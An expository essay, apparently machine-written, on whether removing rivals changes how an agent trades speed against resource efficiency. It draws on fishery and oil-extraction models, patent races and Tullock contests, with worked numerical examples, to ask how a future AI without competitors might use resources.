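# Does removing competition change how an AI agent trades speed against efficiency?

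## What speed, efficiency and competition mean for an agent

In economics and in artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a person, a fishing company or a program that writes software. An agent can often get a result sooner by using more resources, or later by using fewer. This choice is the speed-efficiency trade-off. Rivals seem to push agents towards speed. For example, a fishing crew that expects other boats tomorrow has a reason to catch fish today that it would otherwise leave to grow.

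Rivals are one reason for an agent to hurry, so an agent without them might slow down and waste less. But if most of its haste came from its own goals, removing the rivals would change little. The question matters for AI because some future system might hold so much power that nobody could compete with it. It concerns how AI agents themselves behave, which is separate from whether AI companies cut corners because they are racing each other.

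### The same work at different prices

AI agents already face this trade-off in a simple form. Developers pay for language models by the token, a fragment of a word. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a million output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 cost $20 at standard speed and $40 in fast mode, which delivers up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second. The price falls to $10 for customers who submit their requests as a batch and wait for the answers. Anthropic's *Fast mode* states that the fast setting runs the same model with the same abilities. An agent that needs ten million output tokens to finish a job can therefore pay $400 in fast mode, $200 at standard speed or $100 for a batch, and it should choose the batch if it loses nothing by waiting.

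Generating tokens faster uses more hardware time per token, for reasons Erdil (2025) works out in *Inference economics of language models*. Prices alone don't prove this, since a company might simply charge hurried customers more. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that make up the model) from memory. One reading can serve many customers at once, so handling requests in large groups lowers the cost of each token. To go faster, a provider spreads the model over more chips so that each has less to read, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging results. Smaller groups of requests shorten those exchanges but leave the hardware less busy.

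In Erdil's simplest multi-chip calculation, the fastest possible service costs only about three times the minimum cost of the arithmetic. Erdil calls this unrealistic because it ignores limits on how much data the network can carry, and notes that real costs per token vary much more. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the calculation gives a maximum speed of 234 tokens per second, on 26 chips, and adding more chips would slow the output.

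Even erasing a single bit involves a trade-off between speed and efficiency. Landauer's bound is the minimum energy required, and only an infinitely slow process reaches it. Experiments cited in *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) suggest that erasing the bit in a time τ takes extra energy proportional to 1/τ.

### Reasons to hurry

The obvious reason for an agent to hurry is that somebody else may get there first. The rival hazard is the chance per unit of time that this happens. Economists have studied it mostly in patent races, contests in which only the first to make an invention gets the reward. Reinganum writes that a firm in such a race "can be pre-empted at any time by a rival firm". The hazard can change over time. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm's chance of making the discovery depends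 on how long it has been working on it.

An agent may also hurry because of its terminal goal, which is what it wants for its own sake. A late result is worth much less than an early one if the goal is to cure a patient, but lateness hardly matters if the goal is to know the trillionth digit of pi at some point. The discount rate measures this impatience as how fast a result loses value to the agent the later it comes. At a discount rate of 0.01 per year, a result that arrives in a year is worth about 1 per cent less than the same result now.

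A weak AI model may not have a stable discount rate. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the discount rates of AI models and found them three to eight times lower than people's, but unstable. Writing out its reasoning made one small model more impatient and a somewhat larger one more patient. Another test offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller payment could meet. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model they studied most closely, still picked the ten-year payment about half the time, and its answers depended on the order of the options. The best commercial models chose coherently in 95 to 100 per cent of cases.

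Finally, the resource itself may shrink while the agent waits. Fruit rots, ice melts, and stars burn fuel that nobody is using. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that each century of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10³⁸ potential human lives, if we count simulated minds running on the energy of the stars. He still concludes that reducing risk matters more than speed for someone who wants as many good lives as possible. Because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

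The expansion of the universe adds to the loss because it limits how far away anything can be and still be within reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) maps this and other causal limits. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) puts the relative loss at only about one part in five billion per year. This is consistent with Bostrom's huge number, since a tiny share of an enormous stock is still enormous. The share is what matters when choosing between fast and slow, because rushing also uses up a share of the stock. At Ord's rate, a rush that used up 1 per cent of the reachable resources would have to save about 50 million years to make up for that loss.

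### A small model

The numbers in what follows are invented, and the model is only an illustration. An agent wants a prize worth V. If it gets the prize at time T, the prize is worth V·exp(−rT) to it, where r is its discount rate. Finishing by time T costs k/T, which the agent commits at the start, so finishing in half the time costs twice as much. (Fast mode is slightly kinder than this: up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price.) The agent picks the T that maximises

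V·exp(−rT) − k/T.

At the best T, the value of finishing a moment sooner equals the added cost, so rV·exp(−rT) = k/T². With V = 100, k = 10 and r = 0.01, the agent finishes at about T = 3.2 and spends about 3.1.

If a rival may take the prize first, at a constant rate h, the chance that the prize is still there at time T is exp(−hT). The agent's expected value becomes V·exp(−rT)·exp(−hT) = V·exp(−(r+h)T), so the rival hazard adds to the discount rate. With h = 0.24, the agent finishes at about 0.69 and spends about 14.5. An agent with no rival and a discount rate of 0.25 does the same, because it solves the same equation.

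| | No rival (h = 0) | Rival (h = 0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient agent (r = 0.01) | finishes at 3.2, spends 3.1 | finishes at 0.69, spends 14.5 |
| Impatient agent (r = 0.25) | finishes at 0.69, spends 14.5 | finishes at 0.51, spends 19.5 |

Removing the rival cuts the patient agent's spending by nearly four fifths but the impatient agent's by only about a quarter, so the effect of removing competition depends on how impatient the agent is.

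Physical loss adds to the total rate in the same way, so if the prize shrinks at a rate d, the total is r + h + d. With d at Ord's one part in five billion per year and the other two at zero, the agent in the model would take about 22,000 years to finish the job. With all three at zero, it would never finish, because every delay saves it a little.

Two agents in the table behave identically, but only one is wasteful. Acquisition is wasteful here if an agent spends more on gaining resources, or gains them sooner, than would best serve the combined goals of everyone involved. Suppose the patient agent's rival is just as patient and would make equally good use of the prize. Economists compare such cases with the choice of a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximises the total value to all users. The planner would send only one of the two, at the slow pace, and spend 3.1. Instead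 the patient agent spends 14.5, and if its rival does the same, they spend 29 between them on a prize worth 100. Dissipation, the share of a prize's value that contestants together spend trying to win it, is then 29 per cent.

The impatient agent without a rival also spends 14.5, but it is the only party involved, and it is willing to spend that much to get what it wants. Its spending becomes wasteful once someone else has a stake in the resources, such as people who wanted to use them later. This case, which involves no rival, is the worrying one for AI.

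Among other things, the model doesn't account for how real rivals speed up when they see the agent speed up. It also leaves out the possibility that going faster itself raises the risk of losing everything, which leads Bostrom to put safety ahead of speed.

### Telling the causes apart

The equivalence between danger and impatience extends from a single prize to the sequences of decisions in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) set this out in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. Suppose one agent lives in a safe world and multiplies the value of a reward by a factor γ for every step it has to wait, while another doesn't discount but has a chance of 1 − γ of dying at each step. Whatever plan the two follow, every action has the same value for both. The danger can be anything that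 ends the agent's run, so an agent without rivals might still hurry because it expects an accident or a shutdown.

The pattern of an agent's impatience over time doesn't necessarily reveal its cause. People's impatience tends to be hyperbolic, which means it is steep for short delays and flatter for long ones. Someone may prefer $1 million today to $1.1 million tomorrow, yet prefer $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365. Fedus and colleagues show that an agent with no impatience gets the same curve if it is unsure how dangerous its world is. They trained an agent to discount hyperbolically in a world without danger, then compared its estimates with the undiscounted value of paths in a dangerous world, where longer paths led to larger rewards. When the discounting matched the danger, the estimates were almost exactly right.

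Watching a hasty agent, however closely, does not show why it is hasty. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's goals from its actions, has a more general version of this problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect knowledge of an agent's behaviour in one environment does not determine its goals. With n situations and m possible actions in each, it takes n × m numbers to describe how much the agent values each action in each situation. Its behaviour supplies only n × (m − 1) of them, because the probabilities of the actions in any one situation must add up to one, so n numbers remain undetermined.

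Cao and colleagues also prove that an observer can identify an agent's reward function, up to a constant, by seeing it pursue the same goals under two different discount rates or in two sufficiently different environments. Their proof assumes the discount rates are known, but an observer trying to explain haste usually doesn't know the rate and may not even know the form of the discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to agents with hyperbolic and similar discounting, and finds that some ambiguity remains there too, even with infinite data.

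Finding out why an agent hurries requires varying its rivals and its goals separately, holding one fixed while changing the other. In the small model, removing the rival is enough to distinguish two agents that had behaved identically. The patient agent slows from 0.69 to 3.2, while the impatient one, which never had a rival, continues as before.

Researchers can change a person's rivals much more easily than the person's goals, but with AI agents they can try to change both. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner, chose later options when the prompt was oriented towards the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. They call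 this evidence suggestive, and making the pattern stronger worsened the model's writing.

### What "removing competition" can mean

Three different changes go by the name of removing competition, and they need not have the same effect on haste.

Removing competition may leave a stock with only one user. Fish in the open sea are a common-pool resource, which means that several users can draw on them and what one takes is lost to the others. A sole owner controls the whole stock and bears all the later losses from using it now. If a single company holds all the rights to a lake, nobody else will catch the fish it leaves.

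Removing competition may instead leave one seller in a market. A monopoly seller can raise the price by selling less, so it has a reason to hold back that is unrelated to conserving the stock. The company with the lake is not a monopoly if its fish compete with fish from many other lakes. A marketing board that sells the whole catch of a hundred independent boats is a monopoly seller, but the boats may still race each other for the fish.

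Removing competition may also leave one power in the world. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. An outcome is unipolar if one agent or unified group holds such power, and multipolar if several independent agents hold power and none can dictate to the rest. Bostrom sees it as one advantage of a singleton that it could prevent a race to colonise space that would burn up resources everyone might have shared.

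A singleton could be a single mind, but it could also be a democratic world republic containing many agents with their own goals. Those agents could overfish a lake, as people do now, unless the singleton made and enforced rules against it. Even a world government would not count as a singleton, on Bostrom's definition, if it had rivals within reach, such as independent space colonies or alien civilisations.

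## One user or many drawing on the same stock

Since the 1950s, economists have compared sole owners with users who share a stock, mostly using mathematical models of fisheries and oil fields. These models allow a clean comparison because the economist can remove the rivals without changing the users' patience, but they aren't evidence of how real crews behave.

### Open access and the sole owner

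Gordon (1954) explained in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* why a fishery that anyone may join ends up with too many boats. He had surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island, Canada, in 1951. According to *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, lobster landings there had not risen in years, although the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially.

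A lake with invented numbers illustrates the argument. A boat costs $4,000 a year to run, including a living for its crew. More boats leave fewer fish to breed, so in the long run each of n boats lands fish worth 20 − n thousand dollars a year. With eight boats on the lake, each lands $12,000 worth and makes a surplus of $8,000. That surplus attracts a ninth boat, which lands $11,000 worth and makes a surplus of $7,000. But the ninth boat also reduces the catch of each of the other eight by $1,000, so it adds only $3,000 to the total catch, less than it costs to run. Its owner ignores this loss because other people bear it. Boats keep arriving until there are sixteen, each landing $4,000 worth and making no surplus.

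Eight boats is the best number for the lake as a whole. They land $96,000 worth of fish for $32,000, while sixteen boats spend $64,000 to land $64,000 worth. Gordon thought most of what people call overexploitation reflects the fact that "the natural resources of the sea yield no economic rent", where rent means the surplus of revenue over cost.

Better equipment can make matters worse by lowering costs. If a boat costs only $1,000 a year, people keep adding boats until there are nineteen, and the value of the total catch falls to $19,000. Dasgupta and co-authors likewise find that a fall in harvesting costs can ruin an unmanaged common.

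Scott (1955), in *The Fishery*, showed that whether a sole owner solves the problem by stopping at eight boats depends on how far ahead the owner looks. Having no rivals lets an owner benefit from restraint, but the owner will hold back only if it values later catches. *Tribute to Anthony Scott*, by one of his co-authors, explains that an owner who cares only about the current season gets the same outcome as a fishery without an owner. In the lake example, the ninth boat does little harm in its first year because the fish are already there. The harm comes later, when fewer fish have bred. An owner who ignores later years therefore sends out every boat that covers its costs this season, and ends up with sixteen.

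Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) made the problem famous with its example of herdsmen who keep adding cattle to a shared pasture until they ruin it. Karpoff (2021) objects that Hardin blamed freedom in a world of limits, when Gordon and Scott had already traced the problem to rights of use that exclude nobody. In *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, Akao and Sorger (2012) write that Hardin's story fits a resource that newcomers can always start using. The outcome is harder to predict when a fixed group of users watch each other and plan ahead.

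### Two rivals who look ahead

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) analyses two far-sighted countries that share a stock of fish. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) solves the model in full. Each season starts with a stock x. The countries take c₁ and c₂, and what they leave grows to (x − c₁ − c₂)^α by the next season, with α between 0 and 1. The stock is measured in units that make an unfished stock settle at 1. If α is 0.5 and the countries leave 0.25, the stock grows back to 0.5.

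Each country's utility, or satisfaction, from a catch is the logarithm of the catch, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one. Each country weights next season's utility by β relative to this season's, with β = 0.95 for a patient country. The countries eat their fish and don't sell any, so prices don't matter.

Write D for αβ. In this model, the value to a country of starting a season with stock x is log(x)/(1 − D) plus a constant. A country that takes c and leaves s in the water therefore chooses them to maximise

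log(c) + [D/(1 − D)]·log(s).

Each fish the country takes is one fewer in the water, so at the best choice the last fish is worth the same caught or left. This gives s = c·D/(1 − D), where s is the amount of fish left and c is the amount taken. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.95, D is 0.475, and the country wants to leave about 0.9 fish for every fish it takes.

A social planner who manages both countries' fishing applies this rule to the total catch and leaves a share D of the stock, or 47.5 per cent. Two rival countries each apply the rule only to their own catch. Each leaves 0.9 fish for every fish it takes, but the other country takes just as many. If each country catches c and s is the amount left, the stock x equals 2c + s, and the share left is D/(2 − D), or about 31 per cent.

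Starting from an unfished stock, the rivals catch more than the planner in the first season (0.69 against 0.53) and slightly more in the second (0.38 against 0.36). From the third season onwards they catch less, and in the long run their catch is about 14 per cent smaller.

A sole owner with β of about 0.62 would deplete the stock just as fast, since 0.5 × 0.62 is also 31 per cent. Having one rival thus has the same effect on a patient owner as believing that the whole stock has about a one in three chance of vanishing each season. The same reasoning extends to n users, who together leave a share D/(n − (n − 1)D):

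| Patient users (β = 0.95) | Share of stock left each season | Long-run total catch per season | β of a sole owner who depletes as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 15% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 8% | 0.08 | 0.17 |

In this model, removing the rival always leaves more of the stock, but how much more depends on how patient the remaining user is. A user with β = 0.62 leaves 18 per cent of the stock when it has a rival and 31 per cent when it is alone, which is only as much as two patient rivals would leave. A very impatient user, with β = 0.1, leaves 2.6 per cent when it has a rival and 5 per cent when it is alone, so removing the rival makes little difference to the stock.

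The exact percentages come from the logarithm and the growth rule, which Levhari and Mirman chose because they make the equations solvable. The contrast is starker under another growth rule that Amir and Nannerup consider, in which the stock multiplies by a constant factor a each season. The planner's stock then changes by a factor of aβ per season, and the rivals' by aβ/(2 − β). (The paper prints these two formulas the wrong way round.) With β = 0.95 and growth of 8 per cent (a = 1.08), the planner's stock grows by 2.6 per cent a season, while the rivals' shrinks by 2.3 per cent a season towards zero.

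If growth is only 4 per cent, however, the planner's stock also dwindles to nothing, at 1.2 per cent a season. The stock grows too slowly to be worth the wait at that degree of impatience, so running it down is not a mistake, even though the planner has no competitors. A sole owner conserves a resource only as much as its own goals make worthwhile.

### Commitments and threats

Two countries that share a fish stock can avoid overfishing even when each chooses its catches selfishly. Amir and Nannerup show that if both commit at the start to a complete schedule of catches, they follow the planner's path exactly.

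The reason is that a rival bound to a schedule can't catch more when there are more fish. Normally each country takes a certain share of whatever it finds, so if one country spares some fish, the other catches more next season and gets part of the benefit. If the rival is bound to a schedule, the country that spared the fish gets the whole benefit. Amir and Nannerup suggest that regulators could require users to submit binding plans, and note that no user could gain by breaking its plan alone. They limit the proposal to cases where the users don't compete for customers and chance plays no role in how the stock grows. Few real fisheries would qualify, since fish stocks depend on the weather, among other things.

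Rivals who remember the past can also restrain each other without a regulator. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) studies this in the same fish war. Each country keeps to an agreed catch as long as the other does, and if either cheats, both return to overfishing permanently. The threat keeps them on the planner's path only if they are patient enough. With α = 0.5, it works at β = 0.95, but below a β of about 0.55 each country prefers to cheat because the punishment comes too late to matter much. Impatience therefore raises the catch each rival wants and weakens the agreements that could have limited it.

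### Stocks that do not regrow

Oil and metal ore do not replenish, so the only choice is when to use them. Harold Hotelling worked out the basic rule for exhaustible resources in 1931. Suppose many owners each have their own oil field and extraction costs nothing. An owner can sell a barrel today and bank the money, or sell it later. If owners expected the price to rise faster than the interest rate, they would all keep their oil, and if they expected it to rise more slowly, they would all sell at once. They will therefore sell some oil every year only if the price rises at exactly the interest rate.

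These owners compete for customers, but none can take another's oil. Hotelling and later economists thought that a monopoly seller would extract more slowly than such an industry. Stiglitz (1976), in *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*, found that this effect is weaker than it looks and can disappear. An ordinary monopolist raises its price by producing less in total, but one with a fixed stock of oil will eventually sell all of it, so it can only move sales from one year to another.

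Whether a monopolist gains by moving sales from one year to the other depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. To sell one more barrel, the monopolist has to lower the price on all its barrels, so the extra income, or marginal revenue, is less than the price. If the elasticity is always 2, marginal revenue is always half the price, so the two rise at the same rate. The monopolist can't gain by changing its timing when marginal revenue rises at the interest rate, and this happens exactly when the price rises at that rate. It therefore sells on the same schedule as the competitive industry. With 100 barrels to sell over two years, an interest rate of 10 per cent and the same demand in both years, both would sell about 55 barrels in the first year and 45 in the second.

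If extraction costs money, a monopolist extracts oil more slowly than a competitive industry would. With a demand elasticity of 2 and a constant cost c per barrel, it wants half the price, less c, to rise at the interest rate, which means the price minus 2c must also rise at that rate. It therefore behaves like a competitive industry with twice the costs, which has more reason to wait because paying costs later saves interest. The monopolist also extracts more slowly if demand becomes more elastic over time, for example because substitutes appear. Customers have fewer alternatives now than they will later, so the monopolist charges them more now and leaves more oil for later.

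Stiglitz calls the monopolist's slower extraction excessively conservationist because, if the monopoly ended, today's consumers could compensate future consumers for the higher prices they would face and still be better off.

Under other conditions a monopolist extracts too fast. Stiglitz gives the case of demand that becomes less elastic over time, though if storage is cheap, speculators will buy the oil early and keep it for later. Lewis (1976), in *Monopoly exploitation of an exhaustible resource*, looked for the conditions that guarantee slow extraction and showed that the result can reverse when they fail. Lewis, Matthews and Burness (1979), in *Monopoly and the rate of extraction of exhaustible resources*, give two realistic examples. A company may have to pay for leases and maintenance for as long as it produces, whatever the amount, which is a reason to finish early. Or demand may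 be more elastic when sales are high, so selling a lot at the beginning reduces the monopolist's income less.

Fischer and Laxminarayan (2004), in *Monopoly Extraction of an Exhaustible Resource with Two Markets*, found another exception that requires neither of these. Suppose a monopolist sells gold for engagement rings, where it has few substitutes, and for electronics, where it has many. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5 for rings and 3 for electronics, the most profitable price for electronics firms is half the price for jewellers. A planner would charge both the same, so the monopolist sells more gold to electronics firms than the planner would and less to jewellers. As prices rise at the interest rate of 5 per cent a year, sales to electronics firms shrink by about 15 per cent a year and sales to jewellers by about 7.5 per cent. Electronics firms therefore use their gold earlier, so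 giving them a larger share speeds up extraction overall. Fischer and Laxminarayan show that the monopolist still extracts too fast if customers can resell gold between the two markets, unless speculators step in.

### Conserving a stock and raising a price

Hotelling's rule changes when oil can seep from one field to another. *Common Property Resources, Storage Facilities and Ownership Structures* (Sinn, 1984) models far-sighted firms that expect their neighbours to pump and sell whatever oil seeps across. In the model, the firms extract too much, and the price rises faster than the interest rate.

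The firms also pay to pump oil into private tanks, although leaving it underground would cost nothing. If there is enough oil to begin with, they keep filling tanks until the ground is empty and sell from the tanks from then on. They extract oil faster than they sell it, and the storage costs are pure waste for the industry as a whole, since an owner of the entire field would have no reason to build the tanks.

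The result depends on what each firm expects of the others. In an earlier model by Kemp and Long, firms did not over-extract, because each assumed that its neighbours would never touch the oil that seeped to them and that it could get the oil back later. Sinn objects that this assumes away the fear that makes a shared pool a problem. His objection seems right for alert rivals, but it also means that the waste comes from what firms believe about each other as well as from the geology.

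A shared stock and a shared market can thus affect the pace of use separately. *The Effects of Market Structure on Industry Growth* (Koulovatianos and Mirman, 2005) includes both in a single model. It compares one monopolist with two firms that draw on the same stock but sell to separate sets of customers, so neither can undercut the other's price. The two firms always use up the stock faster than the monopolist. Part of the difference may come from the additional demand in the second market, but the firms' equations also contain the fish war's motive for faster use, because each firm will use part of whatever the other leaves.

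When the two firms also compete for the same customers, they still deplete the stock faster than one monopolist would. They also always deplete it faster than two firms with separate customers if the elasticity of demand is below about 2.73. Above that level, they can deplete it more slowly than firms with separate customers, for instance when interest rates are high and the stock has little room to grow.

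A company that takes over a whole industry becomes both the only seller and the only user of the stock, so it may extract more slowly to raise the price, to protect the stock, or both. A fall in extraction after a merger is not enough to identify the motive.

An agent that gathers resources for its own use has no customers and therefore no price to raise. Stiglitz's reasons for a monopolist to go slowly don't apply to it, and neither do the exceptions in which a monopolist hurries. Only the sole owner's reason remains, so the agent will go slowly if using the stock now means losing something it cares about later. Otherwise, the absence of rivals gives it no reason to wait.

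### When rivals leave too much

In most of these models, rivals use a shared stock too fast, but this doesn't always happen. In *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, Dutta and Sundaram (1993) studied fish-war games in which each user responds only to the current stock, not to who took what before. They constructed an example in which selfish users take too little, so the stock stays larger than a planner would want.

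Competition can make users hold back, because even a rule that depends only on the current stock can act as a threat. If each user expects the others to take everything they can once the stock falls below some level, each has a reason to keep it above that level, even if all of them would gain from running it down a little further. Akao and Sorger mention a related case, a model by Dockner and Nishimura in which rivals preserve a stock that cooperating users would choose to exhaust.

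Akao and Sorger go further and prove that almost any smooth path of use, sustainable or ruinous, can be the outcome of some game between selfish users of a common stock. But they choose the users' preferences to produce the path they want, usually by having users care about the size of the stock as well as their catch. Erratic paths also require very impatient users. If a small difference in the stock can double by the next season, the proof only covers users whose β is 0.25 or less.

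In a more standard model, *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* finds infinitely many possible outcomes when the resource is productive enough. All of them involve overuse, but in some the stock stays close to the efficient level for an arbitrarily long time before the users run it down. Overuse is therefore the usual prediction for rivals who share a stock, but its size and timing depend on what they expect of each other. Dutta and Sundaram also prove that memoryless users always do worse than they could have together, even when they underuse the stock.

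## Races and contests for a prize

In a patent race, or a rush to claim an unowned island, whoever comes a close second gets nothing, whereas countries that share a fish stock all get some fish. Arriving just ahead of the others can be worth as much as the prize, so contestants may use extra resources to go much faster than they would want to for its own sake.

### Inventing too early

A race can waste a prize even if only one contestant ever spends anything. Barzel (1968), in *Optimal timing of innovations*, explained why competing firms may invent too soon. As a hypothetical example, suppose a new process costs $100 million to develop. It would earn $5 million a year at today's volume of sales, and this figure grows by 5 per cent a year. The interest rate is 10 per cent. If only one firm can develop the process, each year of waiting saves it $10 million in interest but costs it that year's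 earnings. It therefore waits about 14 years, until the process would earn $10 million a year. By then the process is worth $200 million, twice what it costs to develop.

Now suppose that several firms could develop the process and the first to do so gets a permanent patent. If they all planned to wait 14 years, one of them could develop it after 13 and get the patent, so another would do it after 12. Firms would keep choosing earlier dates until the earnings only just covered the cost. At 10 per cent interest, earnings that start at $5 million and grow by 5 per cent a year are worth $100 million, exactly the cost of development, so some firm develops the process immediately and gains nothing. Waiting would have produced a profit of $100 million in 14 years, which is worth $25 million today. The race eliminates that profit even though the winner spends the same $100 million a lone firm would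 have spent and nobody duplicates its work.

The rush depends on the first firm shutting out the rest. *Late than Early* describes two firms that adopt a new technology. One sells a crude product early, while the other keeps developing a better one. The later firm can earn more, and the race uses up none of the profit.

### Paying at the start or paying as you go

Research is usually less predictable than this, so spending more brings a discovery forward only on average. *Market structure and innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm pays a lump sum at the start for a constant chance of discovery per unit of time. As the number of firms grows, each invests less because it is less likely to win. Their combined chance of discovery still rises, so the discovery comes sooner. Loury also found that each firm invests more than would be best for the firms as a group, and that too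 many firms join if anyone may enter.

Adding a firm reduces what each firm invests only once there are already two. A firm's best investment rises with the rival hazard (its rivals' combined chance of discovery per year) as long as its own chance is larger than the sum of the rival hazard and the discount rate. A patient firm working alone usually meets this condition, so its first rival makes it invest more. With a prize worth 10, a discount rate of 0.05 per year, and a lump sum x that buys a chance of discovery of √x per year, a lone firm invests 0.36. Two firms invest 1.25 each, three invest 1.10 each and ten invest 0.45 each. Cutting the field from ten firms to two nearly triples what each firm invests, but removing the last rival then reduces it by about 70 per cent.

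Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, reached a different result by assuming that a firm's main cost is a running cost, which it pays until somebody makes the discovery. Under this assumption, each firm works harder the more rivals it has. A firm can't recover a lump sum if a rival wins the next day, but it stops paying a running cost when the race ends, so it can afford to spend at a high rate in a race that will soon be over.

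Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, finds it hard to choose between the two models. He sketches a combined model in which a firm buys laboratories at the start and pays researchers as it goes. In this combined model, adding rivals can raise or lower effort. Across the models, though, more rivals bring an earlier discovery.

### A race worked through

Lee and Wilde's model is easy to solve with the same prize and discount rate. Let a firm that spends x per year have a chance of discovery of √x per year, and write a for √x, so the firm spends a² per year. (This is a rate, so it can be larger than 1. At a rate of 4 per year, the average wait is three months.) If the firm's rivals have a combined rate of A, its expected value is

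(10a − a²)/(0.05 + A + a).

As in the small model of patience and danger, the rival hazard adds to the discount rate. Here, though, the rival chooses the hazard. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

2a = 10 − W,

where W is the firm's expected value when it chooses the best a. The left side is the cost of a slightly higher rate of discovery. The right side is what the firm would gain by making the discovery now, which is the prize minus the value of still being in the race.

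For a firm alone, A is zero and the condition becomes a² + 0.1a = 0.5, so a is about 0.66. The firm spends about 0.43 per year and waits about 1.5 years on average for the discovery. Its expected value is about 8.7. The firm has little reason to hurry, because no rival can take the prize and making the discovery now would gain it only 1.3.

For two equal rivals, A equals a and the condition becomes 3a² − 9.9a = 0.5, so a is about 3.35. Each firm spends about 11.2 per year, and the average wait falls to 0.15 years, or about eight weeks. Each firm now expects only 3.3 from staying in the race, so an immediate discovery would be worth 6.7 more to it. Together the two firms expect 6.6, compared with 8.7 for a firm with no rival.

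Most of this spending is a response to the other firm's spending. If one firm spent only 0.43, as it would without a rival, the other's best reply would be to spend 4.2. The best reply to 4.2 is 8.6, and the best reply to 8.6 is 10.5. The two firms settle at 11.2 each, where neither gains by changing its spending.

Discounted to the start, the prize is worth 9.29 with one firm and 9.93 with two rivals, so the extra speed has some value. But expected spending, discounted the same way, rises from 0.61 to 3.32, and this increase is more than four times what the extra speed is worth.

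This comparison still makes the race look better than it is, because a second laboratory is useful even without competition. Doubling the spending in one laboratory doesn't double its chance of discovery, so dividing the work between two is more efficient. A single owner of both laboratories would spend 0.23 per year in each and wait about a year for the discovery. The rivals together spend about fifty times as much per year.

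| Number of laboratories | Each spends per year if they are rivals | Average wait in years if they are rivals | Combined value if they are rivals | Combined value under one owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.5 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 16.0 | 0.08 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 22.4 | 0.02 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

The first rival causes most of the loss. A regulator who cut the number of firms from ten to two would recover 1.3 of the lost value, and cutting it to one would recover another 2.1. Vickers points out that yearly spending overstates how much each firm spends in total when many compete, because the race ends sooner. With two firms, each spends about 1.7 on average before somebody wins, and with ten, each spends about 0.5.

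Here too, removing the rival reduces an impatient firm's spending by a smaller proportion. With a discount rate of 3.4 per year, a firm spends about 15.5 per year against an equally impatient rival and 11.2 alone, a cut of 28 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the patient firm.

### Contests that produce nothing

More spending in a race for an invention at least brings the invention sooner, while in other contests it changes only who wins. Corchón gives the examples of a lawsuit over a piece of land, lobbying over a law, and war in *The theory of contests*. The usual model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Each of n contestants chooses an amount G to spend on a prize worth V, and its chance of winning is its Gᵐ divided by the sum of everyone's Gᵐ.

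The exponent m measures how strongly extra spending affects the chance of winning. When m is 1, a contestant that spends twice as much as its only rival wins about 67 per cent of the time. When m is 0.1, it wins only about 52 per cent of the time.

Suppose everyone spends the same amount G. If one contestant now spends slightly more, its chance of winning rises by m(n − 1)/(n²G) for each extra unit. It gains by adding more until an extra unit of spending brings exactly one extra unit of expected prize, so

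V·m(n − 1)/(n²G) = 1, which gives G = m(n − 1)V/n².

The n contestants together spend n times this amount. As a share of the prize, the dissipation is therefore

m(n − 1)/n.

With two contestants and a prize of 100, each spends 25 when m = 1 and 2.5 when m = 0.1, so dissipation falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent. The waste that a rival causes therefore depends heavily on how much outspending the other contestant improves the chance of winning. In a race to settle distant galaxies, for instance, the waste would depend on how much earlier a ship arrives if it burns more fuel.

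With a single contestant, the formula gives zero, so all the waste in a pure contest comes from the rivals. Someone with no rival can take the prize for next to nothing, however impatient they are, because the model has no delay that money could shorten.

With two contestants, the formula works only up to m = 2, where each spends 50 for an even chance of winning 100 and so expects no gain. If m is any higher, a contestant would rather stay out than spend the amount the formula gives. *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) showed that contestants in this range randomise their spending instead. In any Nash equilibrium, where no contestant can do better by changing only its own behaviour, they spend no more on average than the prize is worth. Some economists had guessed that they would spend more.

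Adding contestants raises total spending towards m times the value of the prize, so when m = 1, many contestants together spend nearly the prize's full value. Hartley (2001) finds that total spending also approaches this value in large contests between unequal contestants, provided that the first small amount of spending is not infinitely productive.

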